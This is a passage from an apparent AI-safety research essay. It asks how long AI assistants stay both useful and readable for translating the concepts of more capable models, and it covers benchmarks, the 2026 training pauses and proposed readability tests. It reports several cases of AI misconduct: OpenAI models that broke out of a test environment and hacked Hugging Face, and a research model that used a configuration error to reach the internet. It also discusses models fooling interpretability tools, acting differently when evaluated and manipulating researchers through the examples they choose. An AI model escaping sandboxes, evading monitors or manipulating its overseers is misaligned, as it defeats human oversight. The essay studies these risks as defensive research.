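Feedback of this kind is also available for work that is hard to judge directly. It is hard to tell whether a document about company culture is good, but the document may affect profits, which anyone can measure. Likewise, a good idea in capabilities research eventually improves benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that collecting the feedback isn't the dangerous part of automating this research, which may still produce a misaligned system.

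The equivalent test for alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and correct the training. Safer substitutes, such as rewarding research that looks good to human reviewers, may not measure what matters. Griffin thinks the crux is whether any alignment tasks have feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. The answer may depend on how much experiments with current models teach us about superhuman ones, and on how continuously models change.

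Concept translation is better off than alignment as a whole, because people can often check a translation afterwards. Suppose a water company uses a model to run a dam, and an assistant claims to have found the model's representation of "the gate is shut". An engineer can test that translation as often as she likes by looking at the gate. A translation of "the town is safe from flooding" is harder to check, because a dry year would provide almost no evidence about whether it was right, and in a very wet year the company might discover a mistake only when the town flooded. The company could simulate floods, but a simulation might leave out whatever the model had noticed.

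### Will ordinary science supply the missing judgement?

One reply is that companies will develop AI's conceptual skill anyway, because customers need it for ordinary science. Wentworth gave an example in a discussion of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research. He wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, and found one figure of about 10 milliseconds and another of about one. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both. He thinks one figure rested on an unstated assumption. The chemical probably leaves the gap between the cells well before they reabsorb it, which would explain the difference.

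Noticing a hidden assumption takes conceptual skill, and Wentworth thinks normal science depends heavily on it. He therefore expects the market to push AI towards conceptual skill, and Carlsmith agrees.

But the market may not push far enough. An experiment can test the explanation for the two figures once someone has thought of it, but no experiment can test conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Wentworth added that he can usually confirm a flaw that an AI points out in a theory, but not its claim that nothing is missing. An assistant that states the limits of a translation is making the second kind of claim, because it implies that it hasn't missed any.

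Businesses may also be able to avoid the problem by waiting for results. A commenter imagined giving an AI $100,000 and promising a reward if it made a billion dollars, payable after a year of checks for anything illegal or underhand. The owner wouldn't need to be good at judging the AI's decisions. Carlsmith says it is very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. He also warns that AI might automate the other sciences too late in an intelligence explosion to leave enough time for alignment.

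Interpretability may have an advantage here because it resembles neuroscience. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about AI for AI safety thinks AIs that can explain how the human brain works could probably explain AI models too. The commenter doesn't know whether people would recognise a subtly wrong theory, but thinks it would be hard to produce a small theory that makes many correct predictions and still hides a dangerous error.

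The other reply is that assistants with engineering skill can help conceptual skill arrive sooner, by running the experiments on evaluation that Carlsmith proposes. If these experiments moved its arrival from January 2029 to July 2028, the window in the table would double to 12 months. The experiments would take engineering labour that companies could otherwise use to build their next model.

### Conceptual skill first

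If assistants gained conceptual skill before engineering skill, the window could open early, because human engineers can run the experiments. Suppose assistants develop good judgement in January 2027, and the other dates in the table stay the same. People would have 30 months of useful help from readable assistants, and the first 12 would come before AI progress accelerated.

Carlsmith mentions that conceptual research might be easier to automate because nobody has to wait for an experiment to evaluate it. But people might not realise the window had opened, because with only human engineers they could run fewer tests of whether an assistant's judgement was any good.

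Developers would have to train for this profile. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes one part of the skill, which is extending concepts that people learned from familiar cases to strange ones. Philosophers do this by comparing their intuitions about particular cases with general principles and revising either until the two fit. An AI that tries to be honest, for example, will have to decide what honesty requires in situations no human has faced.

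He calls this philosophy "human-like" rather than "correct" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, people could extend their moral practices in several ways to decide whether to use pigs in medical experiments. They might still want an AI to extend those practices as they would on reflection, even if they can't describe how they extend them.

Carlsmith suspects that something similar happens when science replaces one picture of the world with another. Whether an old concept still applies may depend partly on whether people are inclined to keep using it. If he is right, some questions in concept translation have no answer inside the target model. An assistant could know everything about viruses and still have to work out what people who believed in miasma would want "miasma" to mean once they learned the same facts.

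Carlsmith separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability by default, since a superintelligence would know how people would extend their concepts. Getting it to extend them that way is the bigger problem. But the deferral plan needs the capability early, in systems well short of superintelligence, and Carlsmith adds that training for it could matter in that case.

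Philosophy may also be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research. Researchers can grade old forecasts, or test a safety argument on a system where mistakes do little harm. In ethics they can find out what people come to agree on, but that doesn't show that those people are right.

Carlsmith suggests leaving the most delicate philosophy until later. Developers would first build AIs that don't go rogue and use them for work that doesn't require judgement closely resembling our own. He thinks this includes a lot of conceptual research, though he admits this is controversial. Those AIs would then help people work out how to build systems whose judgement does resemble ours that closely.

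Manipulation may become a problem sooner than that, because even the early AIs will probably be able to manipulate the people they work with. If an AI can predict that people will say yes to one phrasing of a question and no to another, it can't find out what counts as manipulation just by asking them. An assistant that teaches researchers an unfamiliar concept would face the same difficulty, because its choice of examples could decide whether they accept its translation.

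Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* considers the possibility that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default, and suggests designing tests of philosophical ability to reach that competence sooner. But it also concedes that questions with verifiable answers may call for different ways of reasoning than questions without them. If so, training on mathematics and code could keep producing AI that becomes good at engineering first.

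### Unreadable science, readable morals

An AI that became superhuman at biology before other subjects might think about cells in concepts no human could follow, but still mean what people mean by "pain" or "promise". This would surprise Yudkowsky, who expects AIs to differ from us most in their values.

Suppose a drug company asks an assistant whether a target model predicts that a new medicine will hurt anyone. The assistant answers yes, because the medicine disturbs a process in the cell that the assistant can describe only in its own terms. The researchers understand the answer but not the argument for it.

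People could still check how reliably an assistant predicts whether a medicine will cause harm by giving it data from old trials, hiding the results and counting how often it is right. They could also test a new medicine on cells. The window would have closed for explanations about cells, but assistants could still help people decide what counts as harm.

Researchers could also use proofs and planted concepts to test tools that an assistant builds on mathematics nobody understands. Someone would still have to judge whether the formal definitions capture the intended ideas, and Carlsmith points out that no formal method can settle that.

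So losing the strongest domain first may do less damage than the formula for t_L suggests, provided that domain has good experiments or proofs. If moral concepts became unreadable first, as Yudkowsky's view implies, people would have no good experiments or proofs to rely on instead.

### Unreadable writing, readable internals

Written reasoning could also become unreadable before internal representations do, which is the direction in which the results on GPT-6 Astra and the Jacobian lens point. If either method is enough to read a concept, people lose it only when both have failed:

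ℓₖ = the later of the date when written reasoning fails and the date when internals fail

The window would stay open, but following an AI's reasoning would take longer. Suppose an assistant's argument has 200 steps, and a researcher can read a written version in an hour. Reconstructing the argument from the assistant's internal activity, at ten minutes a step, would take her about 33 hours. A team with time to check every written argument might be able to check only a few this way.

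Researchers would also lose a way to test their tools. When a model writes out its reasoning, they can compare the text with what a tool finds inside the model. A mismatch shows that the tool has failed or that the text has left something out. This works only while both are readable, which is a good reason to make many comparisons now.

A worse possibility is that written reasoning fails before tools for reading internals are good enough to replace it. For a while people would have no adequate way to read an assistant, and the window would close. It would reopen if the tools caught up, but a company that had planned for only one opening and one closing date might stop preparing just before then.

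### How uneven current systems are

Mathematics shows how quickly AI can improve at a skill with checkable answers. The best AI score on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

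In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) released 722 manuscripts by a model that the company hasn't made public. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians will have to check those results by reading them, so some of the checking still depends on human judgement even in AI's strongest subject.

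Tests of conceptual skill have given less impressive results. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 work on definitions of 20 everyday concepts, such as a friend, a neighbour and lying. For ten rounds, one copy described a case that the definition got wrong and another repaired the definition. An assistant would need much the same skill to find where a translation fails.

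Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples and accepted 32% of them on average. Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same cases. It agreed with individual human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, but in 96 of the 108 disagreements between a human rater and the model, the model accepted a case the human rejected. For example, it classified children's make-believe without fixed rules as a game, while four of the five humans said it isn't one.

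More rounds didn't produce better definitions. When Drucker and Mahowald let three other models take turns for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, levelled off after the second round. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%, perhaps partly because the easy flaws had gone. The experiment had no human baseline, so we can't say how much better philosophers would have done in the same number of rounds.

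Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested whether models can judge other people's philosophy. They think people agree more easily on how good an objection is than on who is right, so they had experts rate 951 critiques of short texts and asked models to rate the same critiques.

One argument is meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts considered this objection almost worthless, since the premise only describes what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 rated the objection's strength at 0.9 out of 1.

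More capable models generally scored better, which suggests that conceptual judgement improves along with other skills. But reasoning at length before answering didn't typically help, although reasoning models have progressed rapidly in mathematics and coding. Cooper and colleagues also warn that models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, so a model might score well by recognising a style instead of following an argument.

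Researchers have only started to build some of the tests this field needs. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark for whether a model can understand a theory of law and apply it in legal reasoning. Judges with different theories can reach different judgments from the same statutes and precedents. A model that did well would show some ability to extend a concept as a particular person would, which is close to what Carlsmith wants from human-like philosophy.

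These results don't fairly measure how uneven the newest systems are, because they come from models of different ages. The mathematical results come from autumn 2026 models, but Cooper and colleagues and Drucker and Mahowald tested models from 2025 or earlier, and in July 2025 even the best AI solved hardly any Tier 4 problems. Measuring the gap would require giving the same model both kinds of test. The best recent evidence is still the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which fits the engineering-first profile but covers only two papers.

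## Whether the window can be held open

If AI capability grows at a steady pace, the window lasts (L − U)/v. People can lengthen it by slowing AI progress (lowering v), keeping assistants readable at higher levels of capability (raising L), or making weaker assistants useful (lowering U). AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, but never to make time for concept translation.

### Spending restraint inside the window

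Carlsmith argues that if people can slow AI development for only a limited time, they should wait until AI reaches the sweet spot, where it can do a large share of the safety work. Slowing down earlier would give people less help from AI, and slowing down later would mean working with systems that could disempower humanity.

His argument is weaker for concept translation, because people have to do some of that work at human speed. In the earlier example, people needed 7.2 of the programme's 10 months for things like deciding which tests would convince them. If they can do some of this before the window opens, each month of it shortens the remaining programme by a month, which helps as much as an extra month inside the window. Waiting makes sense only for work that people can't do until they have assistants.

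Carlsmith himself thinks the case for waiting is far from conclusive. People may not have a fixed amount of restraint, since an early slowdown could give them practice at coordinating and make later ones easier. He also thinks people are right to distrust a plan to race to the brink of danger and slow down only at the last second, because developers might not slow down in time and the race would have built up momentum.

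### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller-scale training, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported.

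OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, so this pause lasted less than a month.

Anthropic's delay is longer. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than a hundred other employees. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei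 says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Outsiders can't check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic alone knew the original date and decides when it is ready. But in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, so even this critic believes there was some delay.

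The table compares delays of different lengths with two versions of the translation programme from the earlier example, which takes 10 months if a fifth of the work is human-paced and 20 months if half is. It assumes that the whole delay falls inside the window and that people use the delay for translation research.

| Delay | Share of a 10-month programme | Share of a 20-month programme |
|---|---|---|
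| Two weeks (OpenAI, August) | 5% | 2% |
| Six weeks (Anthropic, from November) | 14% | 7% |
| Four months | 40% | 20% |
| One year | 120% | 60% |
| Two years | 240% | 120% |

The companies spent most of the time on work other than translation research. OpenAI secured its research environments, which it says caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic is protecting its models from theft and working on their alignment. The closest they came to translation research was in August, when OpenAI decided to devote more computing power to understanding how its systems reason (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

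Holding back a finished model extends the window even less, because its developer can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The delay gave competitors time to catch up but did not require Anthropic to slow its own research.

### How much slowing down is enough

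Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down enough to get through this stage safely, but he considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. If a slower pace across the industry extended the window by a year, people could finish the 10-month programme. They would need most of a second year to finish the 20-month programme.

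The AI Futures Project thinks even two extra years would be too few. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the safety research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. His goal is high confidence that superintelligent AI is aligned, which requires more than translating a few hundred concepts. But the 36 months of human work used in the table are an assumption, and could easily be too few if he is right about how hard the wider problem is.

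So far, companies have slowed down only voluntarily. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, there were no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. An opinion piece in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), or "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us", argues that a country already behind will never catch up if it slows down. Although this isn't official policy, anyone negotiating an international agreement would have to answer this kind of objection.

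### What one developer can gain by stopping

Suppose the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the frontier by four months. If the leading developer stopped just below L, anyone could download an equally capable model four months later, and models past L would follow. The same would happen if all the leading companies stopped together, unless open-weight developers stopped too or had been making progress mainly by copying the leaders.

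The developer would still benefit, because its assistants would remain readable and its best model would stay the same while they studied it. But after four months, which is 40% of the shorter programme, other people would be running models that also needed translating. The developers of those models might have no readable assistant and no interest in borrowing one.

So restraint by one company can protect a research project for a few months, but it can't hold the window open for everyone. The four months would shrink if open-weight developers used AI to speed up their own research.

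### Limits that depend on understanding

Most of the 2026 pauses ended when a company decided its security was good enough. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits that they won't cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone", such as a successor to tools that monitor the chain of thought. This condition is much closer to what the window requires, because developers would hold capability c below L until someone had raised L.

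Pachocki would compare models by their log-perplexity, which is a model's average surprisal on text or code it hasn't seen. Lower values mean better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* gives OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

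Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses, including that developers use different test data and that reasoning in a chain of thought makes a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Two models could also have the same perplexity while one writes out its reasoning and the other reasons silently, so a limit on perplexity alone might stop a readable model and let an unreadable one through. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, and if the aim is to keep AI readable, a measure of readability should be one of them. He hasn't proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

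Pachocki thinks such limits are necessary because he expects safety research to fall behind. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his view that AI-driven research could bring a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He thinks AI will probably help with alignment and monitoring too, but not fast enough to keep up with that surge at full speed. If so, L will rise more slowly than capability unless developers hold capability back.

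Anthropic is trying a different rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

This rule would help with the third claim about the window, that people use it, because each new assistant would start on safety research. If a company releases a model every four months, 14 days is about a ninth of the time before the next one, while 60 to 90 days is between half and three-quarters of it. But the company could still use older assistants to build its next model during that time. It also decides what counts as safety research, as Tech Trenches complains. Giving safety researchers the newest model first may encourage them to study concept translation with the assistant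 that people find hardest to read.

### Keeping assistants readable

Hubinger thought that overseers with AI help could follow models further than people could alone. Researchers could measure how much further with the auditing game, described in Hubinger's account of Olah's views. One researcher secretly changes a network, perhaps so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. If people with an AI helper can win this game on models where people without one fail, the helper has raised L. The game might overestimate how much the helper adds, because people plant changes that they can describe, and they may not be able to describe an AI's own concepts.

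Developers could also train assistants to keep their written reasoning readable, which has had some success in experiments. Olah proposed a version of this in which a model gets feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. He and his co-authors warned that a model trained to look right in a particular tool might learn to fool the tool's users. It would be safer to reward a model when readers can predict what it will do than when they like what it has written.

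The main drawback is probably reduced capability. A model that writes out steps it could do silently is slower and more expensive to run, and a company that avoids looped designs loses whatever they add. Suppose readability sets an assistant's time horizon back by one doubling, and each doubling takes four months. The assistant then reaches both U and any given L four months later than an ordinary model would. So at a steady pace the delay doesn't shorten the window, and if the training raises L, the window gets longer. But the assistant is always four months behind the models it has to study. A company could accept this for its research assistants alone and sell a different model to its customers.

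### Catching concepts as they form

Another approach is to interpret a model throughout its training instead of only afterward. Olah's team worked on "model diffing", which compares two models and describes their differences in terms of concepts. If overseers compared successive snapshots of the same model, they could see what it had learned between them.

Suppose a shipping company trains a model to predict delays at ports. Halfway through training, researchers find a quantity that wasn't in the previous snapshot. Because they know the model has just trained on reports of dock strikes, they have a good first guess about what the quantity stands for, and they can test it while few other parts of the model depend on it. In the finished model, they might find the same quantity entangled with thousands of later ones and not know where to start.

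People couldn't label all of a model's features themselves. Reading Claude 3 Sonnet's 30 million known features at one minute each would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. AI assistants would have to label nearly all of them while people checked a sample. If the assistants learned the job from human experts, they would also learn the experts' habitual mistakes, and a mistake in an early label could mislead everyone who relied on it later.

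Labels can also go out of date. The quantity that tracked dock strikes might come to track any dispute that slows a port, so researchers would have to keep testing it. They could probably keep up while concepts change gradually. If training reorganised many concepts at once, as happens when science replaces one theory with another, the old labels might be useless when people needed them most. A record of training would also miss any concepts that an assistant invents while it works.

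### How far behind an older assistant can fall

A company can keep a readable assistant by keeping an old model. It doesn't need its rivals' agreement to do this, and its researchers get better at reading the model the longer they study it. But the newer models the assistant has to study keep improving, and eventually the old model won't be good enough for the job.

To work out when, let s be the number of doublings by which U(m), the capability an assistant needs, rises each time target m doubles its time horizon. If the old assistant is d doublings better than its present target requires, it stays useful while the target improves by another

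d / s doublings

Suppose the assistant could still do the work if its time horizon were one-eighth as long, so that d = 3. If s is ½, the target can improve by six doublings, which takes two years at four months per doubling. If s is 1, the assistant can keep doing the work for one year. A fast takeoff with a doubling every three weeks would cut the two years to 18 weeks.

Nobody has measured s for concept translation. Researchers could estimate it now, using models they already have, by giving one assistant a series of increasingly capable targets with planted concepts and recording where it starts to fail. Companies could use the result to decide which old models are worth keeping in working order, and whether they need a new readable assistant every year or every few months.

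### Making weaker assistants useful

The window would open earlier if developers trained assistants specifically to translate concepts. They could plant concepts in thousands of small models, then reward an assistant for choosing the right translation over others that fit the obvious cases equally well, and for correctly predicting where a translation will fail. Current agents do badly at this kind of judgement, but developers could grade it easily because they would know which concepts they had planted. It is unclear whether the skill would carry over to concepts nobody planted.

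Some people will object that this would also speed up capabilities research. Olah agreed that interpretability probably does, but was willing to bet that the benefits outweigh the harm. He thought the effect depends on whether people who understand models can design better ones than automated search can find. If they can, AI will improve faster, but developers will also understand what they build. If they can't, interpretability won't speed up progress much.

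That argument is less reassuring for a specialised assistant. An AI that can tell when an experiment has settled a question would be useful in any kind of research, even if its users understood their models no better. In the earlier example, lowering U by one doubling adds four months to the 23-month window, but that gain disappears if the same training makes AI progress about 18% faster. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the assistant away from capabilities research, but it would have to resist using one of its best research tools there.

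Carlsmith lists faster capabilities research among his lesser worries about using AI for safety. He also worries about starting too soon, when waiting for slightly more capable AI would make the work much more efficient. For concept translation, an early start would waste less, because the next generation of assistants could still use the planted models and the tests.

### How to tell whether the window is open

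A company that wants to slow down during the window has to know when the window is open. The start and end of the window need different tests, because an assistant can be readable without being useful.

Researchers could detect the window's opening by giving two groups of people the same target models with planted concepts, and giving only one group an assistant. Each concept would have several translations that fit all the clear cases. If the group with the assistant chose the right translation much more often, the assistant would have passed U for concepts of that kind.

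To detect the closing, researchers could repeat a version of the forty-hour test on every new generation of assistant:

1. They choose 50 concepts that the assistant has relied on in real research. One might be what it means by a "clean" experiment.
2. The assistant explains each concept to a person, who has forty hours to study the explanation and question the assistant.
3. The person predicts how the assistant will apply the concept in 40 new cases, including near misses. She might predict which experiments it will treat as clean.
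4. Someone who has only heard the concept's name makes the same predictions.

Researchers then compare both sets of predictions with what the assistant does. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If people are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 91% with it, the score is 0.7. The reading takes about 2,000 hours, or one working year, for each generation.

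A single low score could be bad luck. The window would appear to be closing if scores fell over several generations and didn't recover when readers got more time. If 160 hours restored the score, the concepts would be harder to read but still readable, and a company could keep the window open by paying for more reading. If 160 hours made no difference, we would be close to L or already past it.

The average could hide the problem at first. Suppose 45 of the 50 concepts keep a score of 0.7, while the five that concern the assistant's own standards fall to 0.2. The average falls only to 0.65. If scores typically differ by about 0.25 from one concept to another, chance alone could easily produce a change that size. Researchers would need to score each kind of concept separately, with many more examples of the kinds they expect to lose first.

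Other delays are harder to avoid. Researchers can test only concepts they have noticed, so concepts they can't find would never lower the score. An assistant's explanation might predict its behaviour in all 40 cases but fail in stranger ones, as a human simulator's answers would. The assistant might also behave differently during the test. Pachocki expects models to become better at noticing when someone is evaluating them, which is a good reason to compare the predictions with records of ordinary work. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so if a single release crosses L, the first bad score will come from an assistant that people already can't understand.

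A company could limit the damage by waiting for each generation's results before using the model to build the next one. With fifty readers working at once, the forty-hour round takes one week and the 160-hour round takes four. Anthropic's 14-day wait is long enough for the first round but not for both. A 60-day wait would leave almost four weeks to set up the test and argue about the results.
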